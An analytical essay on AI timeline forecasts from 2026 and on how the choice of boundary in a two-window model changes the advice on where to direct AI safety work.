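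The main objection to this method is that dividing an event into many steps tends to produce a probability that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. People find it hard to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded. If machines already learned faster than humans, for example, they could help design cheaper chips and better robots, so those steps would be much more likely than they look now. People also tend to leave out other routes to the same result. And multiplying many probabilities gives a low answer even when each estimate sounds generous, since ten steps at 90% each give 35%.

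Multiplying the estimates gives the right answer if all ten steps are necessary and each estimate takes full account of the earlier ones. The objection is that people rarely manage this, and the final figure looks more solid than the guesses behind it. Beckstead, who had defined AGI in a similar though looser way, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%, about fifty times the two contestants' figure. Dropping the three steps about cost, robots and supply would close less than half of that gap in percentage points, so he and the contestants must also have disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

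### Has it already arrived?

With a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the most advanced AI of the time should count as AGI. Toby Ord responds in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that he would set the bar a bit higher, but he agrees that the matter is now debatable.

Hendrycks and colleagues' tests give a more specific reason for doubt. GPT-5, released only the year before the article, could not store any new long-term memories, which is a serious gap in a system meant to match a well-educated adult. But a person with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent, so someone who defines AGI by reasoning and breadth of knowledge could accept the test result and still agree with the article.

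AI researchers are divided too. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October survey of 103 of them by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. On that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using a much stricter definition, gave a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The two groups were different people, so the gap can't all be attributed to the definitions. The panel was also asked for the year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than the year it arrives.

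Ord thinks that terms such as AGI are useful despite their vague edges, but much less useful to people who are already close to what they describe. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. From the ground, hikers can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud, and they can pack ropes because they know they will not be able to see far. As they climb, a faint haze slowly thickens around them. Nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud, although everyone later agrees that they have come out above it.

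He is right that a vague term can be good enough for deciding whether to prepare, since preparation is needed wherever the threshold lies. But the two-window model also needs a rough arrival date, and a vague term makes that hard to estimate even when arrival seems distant. In 2016, when researchers thought high-level machine intelligence was 45 years off, Grace and colleagues already found a gap of more than sixty years between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations.

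The other half of Ord's claim, that these terms work badly close up, fits what forecasters now do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who discuss timelines are often talking about different things. He uses narrower milestones, such as AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do all digital tasks. These are also somewhat vague, since people could argue over what "fully" means, but the range of disagreement is smaller.

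Ord sets his threshold at the point where AI changes civilisation dramatically, because many plans have to pay off before then. As examples, he suggests AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could come years apart, and the right one depends on the plan, so someone designing retraining programmes would care most about unemployment.

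The ability to take over matters most for the safety problem in Cotton-Barratt's model. A system might have that ability while it was still too expensive to replace most workers, had no robots to control and ran in only one company's data centre. A planner who waited for AI to automate every occupation could therefore be decades too late.

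## How likely is arrival in each window according to forecasts in late 2026?

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave a median of 0.22 for p(S)/p(L), the odds of AI-soon against AI-later. If planners keep his window lengths but count from 2026, the soon window ends in 2046 and the later one in 2096. Few forecasters give a probability for either window, so planners must estimate the odds from the dates that forecasters do give.

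### What forecasters expect

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the contributors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

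Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That isn't a safe assumption. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Two founders of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have also moved their dates closer. One of them, Demis Hassabis, told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October that AGI could be two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had said five to ten years in December 2025. He gave no probability, and he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously.

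Shane Legg gives probabilities for "minimal AGI", which he defines in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* as an artificial agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that by about the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%, after a run of AI-assisted results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That report refers only to "AGI", but Legg presumably still meant the minimal kind.

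Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

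Anyone can answer *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. In October 2025 the median answer was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and a quarter after June 2045. In a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the median was September 2032. The median was once 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours.

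Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* gives his distribution for the arrival of AI that could take over from humanity and is doubling the rate of technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

| Who | When stated | Event | Median or probability | Share by 2046 | Share from 2046 to 2096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Likely in 2027 | Over 50% | Not given |
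| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, on the same condition | 35–65% before 2028 | At least 35–65% | Not given |
| Shane Legg | About the end of November 2026 | AGI, presumably "minimal" | 65% by 2028 | At least 65% | At most 35% |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | Not given | Not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 80% by 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens | About 33% | About 45% |
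| Metaculus users | October 2025 | First general AI system publicly announced | June 2033 | About 75% | At most 25% |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | About 60% | About 24% |

### The odds of soon against later

Three of these forecasts contain enough dates to estimate the odds. If the chance of arrival rises evenly between the dates the expert panel gave, it reaches 41% by 2046, assuming AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't lowers this to 33%. The chance of arrival between 2046 and 2096 is another 45%, so the odds of arrival by 2046 rather than in the following 50 years are about 0.7. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the median answers to two separate questions.

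Ord's forecast needs a little more guesswork, since he gave no date between his median in 2038 and his 90% point a century away. If the chance of arrival rises evenly with the logarithm of the waiting time, it is about 60% by 2046 and 83% by 2096. The odds of arrival by 2046, rather than between 2046 and 2096, are therefore about 2.5 to 1. Drawing a straight line between his two points gives nearly the same odds, 2.4 to 1.

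Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance of arrival before June 2045. That makes arrival before then at least three times as likely as arrival between then and 2096, and the ratio could be higher because some of the remaining 25% may fall later.

These figures are roughly three, eleven and fourteen times the 2015 figure of 0.22. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work also implies odds of at least 0.54, provided that nobody slows AI down. This minimum assumes a 35% chance before 2028, with all the remaining probability in the later window.

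Ord and the Metaculus users think transformative AI will probably arrive within twenty years, while the expert panel leans towards the later window. This is partly because the panel's question was strictly worded. The panel also answered before the events that led other forecasters to change their estimates in the autumn.

### What moved forecasts during 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who have published several dates for roughly the same event. During 2025 many of them moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. But everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

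By then, measurements supported the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data that Epoch's researchers had held back. They found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and they credited the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and examined results from unreleased models. They tracked progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5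 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

If that guess is right, then AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level, according to Lifland and colleagues. They had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive of these gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then extrapolated in several ways:

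- One method extends the recent growth in "research taste", roughly the skill of judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. It gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.
- Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated, and it gives late 2027.
- A third extends employees' own estimates of how much AI boosts their work, and it gives mid-2028.
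- The group's full model, restricted to the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, so they are not independent. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report.

That relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how its staff did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from all developors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Outsiders can't settle the matter because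 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

Some observers who expect very fast progress think people overreacted. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, although if nobody slows development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing a similar pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had already estimated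 a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

This argument has little effect on the two-window model, because moving a median from 2030 to 2027 shifts very little probability across a line at 2046. The difference does matter a great deal to someone deciding what to do next year.

### Do the graphs match real work?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks many of these projections rest on the wrong data. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. At 80% success, the best model reached about three hours in spring 2026. Todd has since used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

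Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares such estimates with records of how AI performs on research tasks inside Google and OpenAI. With an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates from the capabilities index were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, overshot by a factor of more than 100.

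He gives two main reasons for the gap. Researchers who build tests prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes ordinary work messy. METR also times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. But this difference in speed explains a factor of ten at most, and the gaps are larger.

A fixed hundredfold gap would delay arrival by only a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, because closing it takes about seven doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Five months is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, the 2027 dates are probably wrong.

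Only a much larger slowdown would move arrival beyond the next twenty years. If the sixteen-minute horizon doubles only once a year, it reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, after thirteen doublings, in 2039. An AI that can usually finish a year-long research task isn't necessarily AGI, but even under this pessimistic assumption it would arrive well before 2046, though after the 2035 boundary that Cotton-Barratt drew.

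Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Both could be right, since companies also spend on staff and experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress would depend more on investors' willingness to keep paying and less on AI improving itself.

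### How well past forecasts have done

By contrast, forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

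He included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. This counts somewhat against Naam's view that progress is mostly visible on tests, because customers were paying for the products.

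The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Inc. Russia reports that in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. In the same survey, the date for machines that can do every task was 2042, earlier than the date for solving a famous open problem, so respondents can't have thought of both questions in the same way.

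Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may not be underestimating how soon AGI will arrive. Some expect rapid gains on benchmarks but think these gains are weak evidence of how close AGI is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AGI is decades away. A model that scores 94% on FrontierMath surprises both of them, but only Lifland has much reason to change his predicted date for AGI.

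Todd also found that forecasts about the wider economy had held up. Most people expected that AI would not have a large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't. The record therefore supports earlier dates for AI's capabilities more than for its effects. The event Ord forecasts includes a doubling in the rate of technological progress, which may be one reason his median is later than those of people who forecast capabilities alone.

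### When "long" came to mean twenty years

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) that "short" and "long" timelines no longer mean what they used to. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years. They argued that preparation should start at once because it could take decades. People with long timelines saw no evidence that such AI would arrive in the next thirty years, if ever, and thought preparing for it was a waste of time.

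By 2025, forecasts from industry leaders and well-known sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years. Amodei, near the early end, had said that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Erdil, a sceptic near the late end, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, a date that would have seemed bold ten years earlier.

The two windows are less useful for describing disagreements than they were in 2015, when people on opposite sides would have put most of their probability in different windows. Amodei's date and Erdil's both fall before 2046, so a planner could accept either and still be planning for AI-soon.

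Toner's description fits some groups better than others. In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that timelines had become short only in technology circles. When someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI would soon replace them, they laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". Inc. Russia reports that in 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to propose a way of putting the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, which physicists had attempted for more than fifty years. This makes the computational physicists' confidence look less justified, although AI that helps with such a problem is still some way from replacing physicists.

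The expert panel is better evidence for the commenter's side, because it shows that many informed people still have long timelines in the old sense. A quarter of the panel's probability for this century falls after 2065, and the median expert gives a 20% chance that most panelists will not agree AGI exists by 2100.

### Looking back at the odds of 2015

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" window closes in 2035. Several of the new forecasts fall well within it, including Legg's 65% chance by 2028 and the dates from Hassabis and the AI Futures Project. Todd's rule for company leaders would at worst triple Hassabis's two to three years, which still gives 2035 at the latest, though Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts.

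With the original boundaries of 2035 and 2085, the odds are at least 1.2 under the Metaculus distribution and about 1 under Ord's. If the expert panel's cumulative probability of arrival rises evenly from zero in 2026 to 25% in 2039, its odds are 0.24, almost exactly what the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers gave in 2015.

The agreement is misleading, however, because their estimate covered twenty years and only nine are left. Suppose they spread their 18% for AI-soon evenly over the period to 2035. About 8 percentage points would fall in the last nine years, against 82% for the later window, which gives odds of roughly 1 to 10. By that measure, the expert panel's odds are more than twice as high as the old estimate implied, and Ord's are about ten times as high. Eleven years without AGI should have made people less confident that it would arrive by 2035, but what they learned about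 AI in those years more than made up for the lost time.

Forecasts made in 2026 can't prove that the estimate from 2015 was wrong, because they are opinions about something that, by most definitions, hasn't happened yet. Many of the same forecasters also moved their dates later as recently as 2025. Even AGI arriving in 2030 would not prove the estimate wrong, since an event with an 18% chance happens about one time in five. The colleague who gave odds of 1.7, or about 63%, would then deserve more credit than the median colleague, but a single outcome would not show which of them had reasoned better from what people knew in 2015, two years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

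Cotton-Barratt's claim that "almost everyone agrees" AI is much more likely to arrive in the later window no longer describes opinion accurately, even with his original dates. Ord thinks the two windows are about equally likely, Metaculus users favour the earlier one, and Legg gives the earlier one at least 65%.

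## What happens to the answer when the boundary moves?

Cotton-Barratt was right that a different cut-off would leave the structure of his analysis intact, but it can change the result a great deal, and the advice changes with the result.

He gave estimates for only one boundary, so his figures can't show how much the answer changes when the boundary moves. Testing another boundary requires further assumptions about how likely AI is to arrive in each year and how quickly work on AI safety accumulates.

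### One forecast and five boundaries

The following illustration closely reproduces Cotton-Barratt's medians, but it is not his. Suppose that AI has a 0.9% chance of arriving in each of the first 20 years and a 1.64% chance in each of the next 50. That makes 18% for AI-soon and 82% for AI-later, so the odds of AI-soon to AI-later are 0.22.

Suppose also that the total amount of work grows continuously at 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. If the total is 1 today, it will be 5 in twenty years and 270 in seventy. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total when AI arrives. That value averages 0.50 over the first twenty years and 0.05 over the next fifty, so the resource ratio is 10. Multiplying by the odds gives 2.2, and the nearsightedness factor of 1.5 raises this to 3.3, which is the direct-work model's original answer.

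In this section, only the boundary moves. The yearly chances and the growth rate stay the same, as does the growth model's ratio for past work, which is set at the median of 3.

| Boundary | Chance of AI-soon | Resource ratio | Direct-work model without nearsightedness | Direct-work model with nearsightedness | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.5% | 8.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
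| 10 years | 9% | 9.1 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 15 years | 13.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| 20 years | 18% | 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 30 years | 34.4% | 12 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

The direct-work model switches from AI-later to AI-soon when the boundary passes about 11 years, or about 8 years with the nearsightedness factor. The growth model switches at about 24 years. Both models therefore favour spending the next hour of work on AI-later if the boundary is five years, and on AI-soon if it is thirty. Between 8 and 24 years, a range that includes the twenty-year boundary, the direct-work model with that factor favours AI-soon and the growth model favours AI-later.

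Other yearly chances and growth rates would fit the 2015 medians equally well, so little weight should be put on the exact break-even points. The direction of the change is much more reliable.

### Why a wider window looks better

In the direct-work model, the value of a unit of work on AI-soon is a sum over the years in the window. Each year contributes the chance that AI arrives that year, divided by the total work done by then. The value of a unit on AI-later is the same sum over the remaining years.

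In the illustration, with chances in percentage points and nearsightedness left out, all seventy years add up to 13.0. Moving the boundary changes only how that total is divided. A boundary at five years puts 3.7 on the AI-soon side and 9.3 on the other. At twenty years the split is 9.0 and 4.1, and at thirty it is 11.3 and 1.8. Anyone free to choose the boundary could therefore get any answer from nearly zero upwards, without changing their mind about when AI will arrive or how much work people will do.

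Almost all of the change in the answer comes from the odds, which rise elevenfold when the boundary moves from five years to thirty. The resource ratio rises by less than half over the same range.

Faster growth in the field would make AI-soon look better at every boundary. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted staff at organisations working on AI safety and found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, to around 600 full-time workers. Using that growth rate in the illustration raises the direct-work ratio at twenty years from 2.2 to 24, before any allowance for nearsightedness, and puts the break-even boundary at under four years. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplied many of the field's early researchers and donors, has grown by 10–25% a year, which would give a twenty-year ratio of between about 3 and about 47.

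But growth like that can't last for seventy years. Six hundred people increasing by 21% a year would become about 370 million. If the rate instead fell to 4% after the first ten years, the ratio at twenty years would be 1.5 and the break-even boundary would be about 12 years, close to the original illustration. Readers also pointed out that the staff count misses people who work on safety at universities and other places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

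### Whether "soon work" is still the same work

A defender of the two-window model could fairly object that this test moves the boundary but leaves the other inputs unchanged. Preparing for AI within five years is a different job from preparing for AI within twenty, so moving the boundary changes what "soon work" means, and every input would need to be estimated again.

At the five-year boundary, the direct-work model without nearsightedness gives 0.40. Present work would have to be about 2.5 times as useful for AI-soon as for AI-later to bring that up to 1. Only one of the five estimates from 2015 was that high, but those researchers were considering a twenty-year window. A ratio of 2.5 might be reasonable for a five-year window because people can foresee the next five years more clearly than the next twenty, but the later window would then start in year six, which they can also foresee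 fairly well.

The split of past work also depends on the boundary. With a ratio of 3, a quarter of all past work was on AI-soon and three quarters on AI-later. If the boundary moves from twenty years to thirty, some of the AI-later work now counts as AI-soon. If a quarter of it does, the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.3, and the growth model gives 0.67, almost exactly what it gave at twenty years. Reclassifying just an eighth of the AI-later work would bring the answer at thirty years down to about 1. So the growth model's answer may switch because the ratio was kept at 3 when it should have fallen.

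The objection also shows that the direct-work model assumes a unit of soon work is equally useful whenever AI arrives in the soon window, and makes the same assumption about later work. Widening the window from twenty years to thirty therefore gives every unit of soon work ten more years in which it could be useful. That could be right for a general result about how to make AI systems honest, but it's plainly wrong for a safety test designed around one company's current model, because moving the boundary doesn't make the test work in 2045.

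The pattern is very different under the opposite assumption, that each unit of work helps only if AI arrives in one particular year, which could be any year in its window. A unit of soon work is then worth the average for its window, not the sum. With boundaries at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, the ratio without nearsightedness is 5.2, 5.4, 5.6, 5.5 and 8.4. The ratio hardly changes until the boundary passes 20 years, and AI-soon comes out ahead at every boundary. How much the boundary matters therefore depends on how many possible arrival years a typical piece of work can serve. Most real work presumably serves more than one year but less than a whole window.

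Fresh estimates can also be biased. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's probability judgments lean towards an even split across whatever categories the questioner lists. Someone who has to divide 100% between "soon" and "later" may start near 50:50, wherever the line is. Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 4.5% chance of arriving within five years, but this bias moves their answer a fifth of the way towards 50%. They would then state 13.6%, and the direct-work ratio would rise from 0.40 to 1.3. At a twenty-year boundary, the same bias would raise the estimate from 18% to 24% and the ratio from 2.2 to 3.2. The bias is largest where the window is narrow, so it could hide much of the change that a new boundary should produce.

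The two-window question also has a bias in the other direction. It asks for the chance of arrival by a set date, and in the survey by Grace and colleagues, that form produced later forecasts than asking for the year by which arrival reaches a set probability. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. A planner who moves the boundary could likewise ask both "how likely is AI by 2036?" and "by what year is AI 20% likely?" and weight the answers equally before settling on new odds.

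### Comparing dates instead of windows

Planners can avoid the boundary altogether by comparing single arrival dates. The value of work that would help if AI arrives at date t is proportional to

f(t) × n(t) / R(t)

Here f(t) is the chance of arrival at date t, n(t) is how useful present work would be then, and R(t) is the total relevant work that people will have done by then. These are the three terms of the direct-work model, applied to one date at a time, and none of them refers to a window.

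In the illustration, a year in the later period is nearly twice as likely to bring AI as a year in the earlier one. But the total is more than seven times as large by year 30, so if present work is equally useful for both, work that would help with arrival in year 5 is worth about four times as much as work that would help in year 30. More generally, with growth at 8% a year, a date ten years further off has to be 2.2 times as likely to deserve the same effort, and with growth at 21% it has to be 6.7 times as likely.

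A real project helps at many dates, so its value is the sum of this expression over all of them, using that project's own n(t). Suppose one project is fully useful if AI arrives within ten years and useless after that. Another is half as useful, but helps whenever AI arrives in the seventy years. The two are nearly equal in value, at 6.2 for the first and 6.5 for the second on the scale used above. The second project doesn't fit naturally into the two-window model because it belongs to both windows.

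Such overlap is common, but Forethought points out that some work for late arrival has to start now. Planners therefore can't do all the work for early arrival first and leave the rest until they know more.

Forethought also compares three dates, 2027, 2035 and 2045, instead of two windows, and sets aside how likely each one is. Planners can add other factors that vary with the date, such as the value of avoiding an AI takeover. Forethought roughly estimates that this value is 55–90% higher if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2045.

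The blog Multiplier has a worked example similar to the date-by-date method. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or go straight into a job. The degree would make their work 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036, with no benefit after that. The example assumes that 15% of all important decisions about AI fall before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036. Without the degree, this person can influence all three periods, for a total of 60. With it, they miss the first period but are 40% more effective in the other two, for a total of 63, so the degree is slightly better.

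The post then adds leverage by counting work before 2029 three times as much, because fewer people are doing it and they can aim it more precisely. The job is now worth 90, and the degree is still worth 63. The author concedes that the multipliers could be completely wrong, because they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the first period would be enough to reverse the choice.

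This example still has boundaries, so leverage drops by two thirds overnight at the end of 2028. Grouping 2034 with 2017 created the same problem on a larger scale. Shorter periods would make the steps smaller, and a separate figure for each year would nearly eliminate them.

A plan built on a full distribution should also change gradually when beliefs do. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tested this for a funder unsure which of two forecasts to believe, with medians of 2027 and 2039. When the funder went from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, changing the plan raised the chance of success by about 40% relative to keeping the old plan. For the reverse switch, the gain was about 20%. When the funder's belief in either forecast moved by less than ten percentage points, changing the plan gained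 little or nothing.

Cook guessed the model's inputs and warned that it has limitations, so the percentages are rough. Still, a funder using this method would not abandon a plan because the boundary moved from twelve years to ten. A funder following the two-window model could, because its result is whichever side is ahead, and the lead can change at a single point.

The date-by-date method needs many more estimates. The two-window model needs only three ratios, and Cotton-Barratt's colleagues already disagreed about those by factors of six to twenty-one. Asking them for f, n and R in each of seventy years would have produced a lot of made-up numbers. A few representative dates, perhaps 5, 15 and 40 years away, would be a reasonable compromise, provided that nobody treats each date as a whole window, with all of that window's probability.

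### Moving the outer limit

The model has a second boundary, at seventy years, and moving it affects the two models very differently. If the later window runs to 100 years and each added year has the same 1.64% as those before it, the yearly figures add up to 149%, so they are no longer probabilities, only relative weights. Dividing them all by 1.49 would turn them back into probabilities without changing their ratios.

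The direct-work ratio barely changes, from 2.21 to 2.17. By year 70, total work is 270 times what it is today, so an extra unit of work now makes almost no difference if AI arrives after that. So in this model, Cotton-Barratt had good reason to leave out later arrival.

In the growth model, the ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.41. Present work doesn't lose value in this model when arrival is more distant, so each added year counts equally, and the thirty extra years increase the later window's weight by 60%. His reason for stopping at seventy years doesn't hold here.

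A planner who relies on the growth model should therefore say how likely arrival after seventy years is. But the model is least believable that far out. If growth levels off or early efforts are forgotten, those years should count for less, and the fall to 0.41 is too large.

### A stricter definition works like a delay

People who use a stricter definition of AGI expect it later. Suppose every possible arrival in the illustration comes ten years later, while the boundary stays at twenty years and the outer limit at seventy. There is then no chance of arrival in the first ten years, and the chance of AI-soon falls from 18% to 9%. The direct-work ratio falls from 2.2 to 0.92 without nearsightedness, and from 3.3 to 1.4 with the factor of 1.5. The growth model's figure falls from 0.66 to 0.36.

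These figures resemble those for a ten-year boundary because delaying every arrival by ten years is the same as moving the boundary ten years closer, except for the arrivals pushed past year 70. If the outer limit moves out to eighty years to keep those arrivals, the direct-work ratio is 0.90, exactly as in the earlier table. A planner who adopts a stricter definition but keeps the twenty-year boundary is in effect using a ten-year one. A delay of about nine years is enough to reverse the direct-work model's result without nearsightedness, and about twelve years with it.

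Delays of this size are realistic. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, asking about every occupation instead of every task delayed the combined forecast's 10% point by ten years, from 2027 to 2037. The delay at the 50% point was far longer, but the early end of the forecast matters most for AI-soon.

Choosing a different kind of event can have a similar effect. The weights in the Multiplier example come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts a 50% chance of full automation of AI research by March 2031. If his weights for when the most important decisions will be made are spread evenly within each period, they reach the halfway point around the end of 2034. That is nearly four years later, although both dates reflect the same view of AI progress.

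The later arrival date under a stricter definition matters only if the work has to be ready for the stricter event. Otherwise, the planner has shrunk the AI-soon window by changing the definition, without gaining any time.

### Fixed windows and rolling windows

A boundary can also move simply because time passes. Planners can keep Cotton-Barratt's original date of 2035 (a fixed window) or redraw the boundary each year (a rolling window).

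Suppose that planners in 2026 still believe the illustration and have learned only that AI didn't arrive in the first eleven years. The fixed window has nine years left, and the direct-work ratio without nearsightedness is 0.59, which favours AI-later. If they use a rolling window instead and move the boundary to 2046, the ratio is 2.9, which favours AI-soon. Multiplying both ratios by 1.5 gives 0.88 and 4.4, so the disagreement remains. The same beliefs lead to opposite advice depending on which window the planners use.

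Real forecasts have changed since 2015, which makes the conflict smaller but doesn't remove it. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply odds of about 0.24 for the fixed window and about 0.7 for the rolling one. If the ratio of past work were still 3, the growth model would convert these odds to about 0.7 and just over 2. The direct-work model would favour AI-soon for both windows. With nine years left in the fixed window, growth of 8% implies a resource ratio of about 6, so that window's odds of 0.24 become about 1.4 before any allowance for nearsightedness.

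A fixed window shrinks to almost nothing as its end date approaches. In 2034 the illustration would give AI-soon a ratio of about 0.05 because only one year would be left, even though arrival in 2036 would be just as urgent as arrival in 2035. A rolling window never closes, so people could tell funders in 2015, 2026 and 2040 that AI might well arrive "within twenty years" without ever reaching a date when anyone could check the claim.

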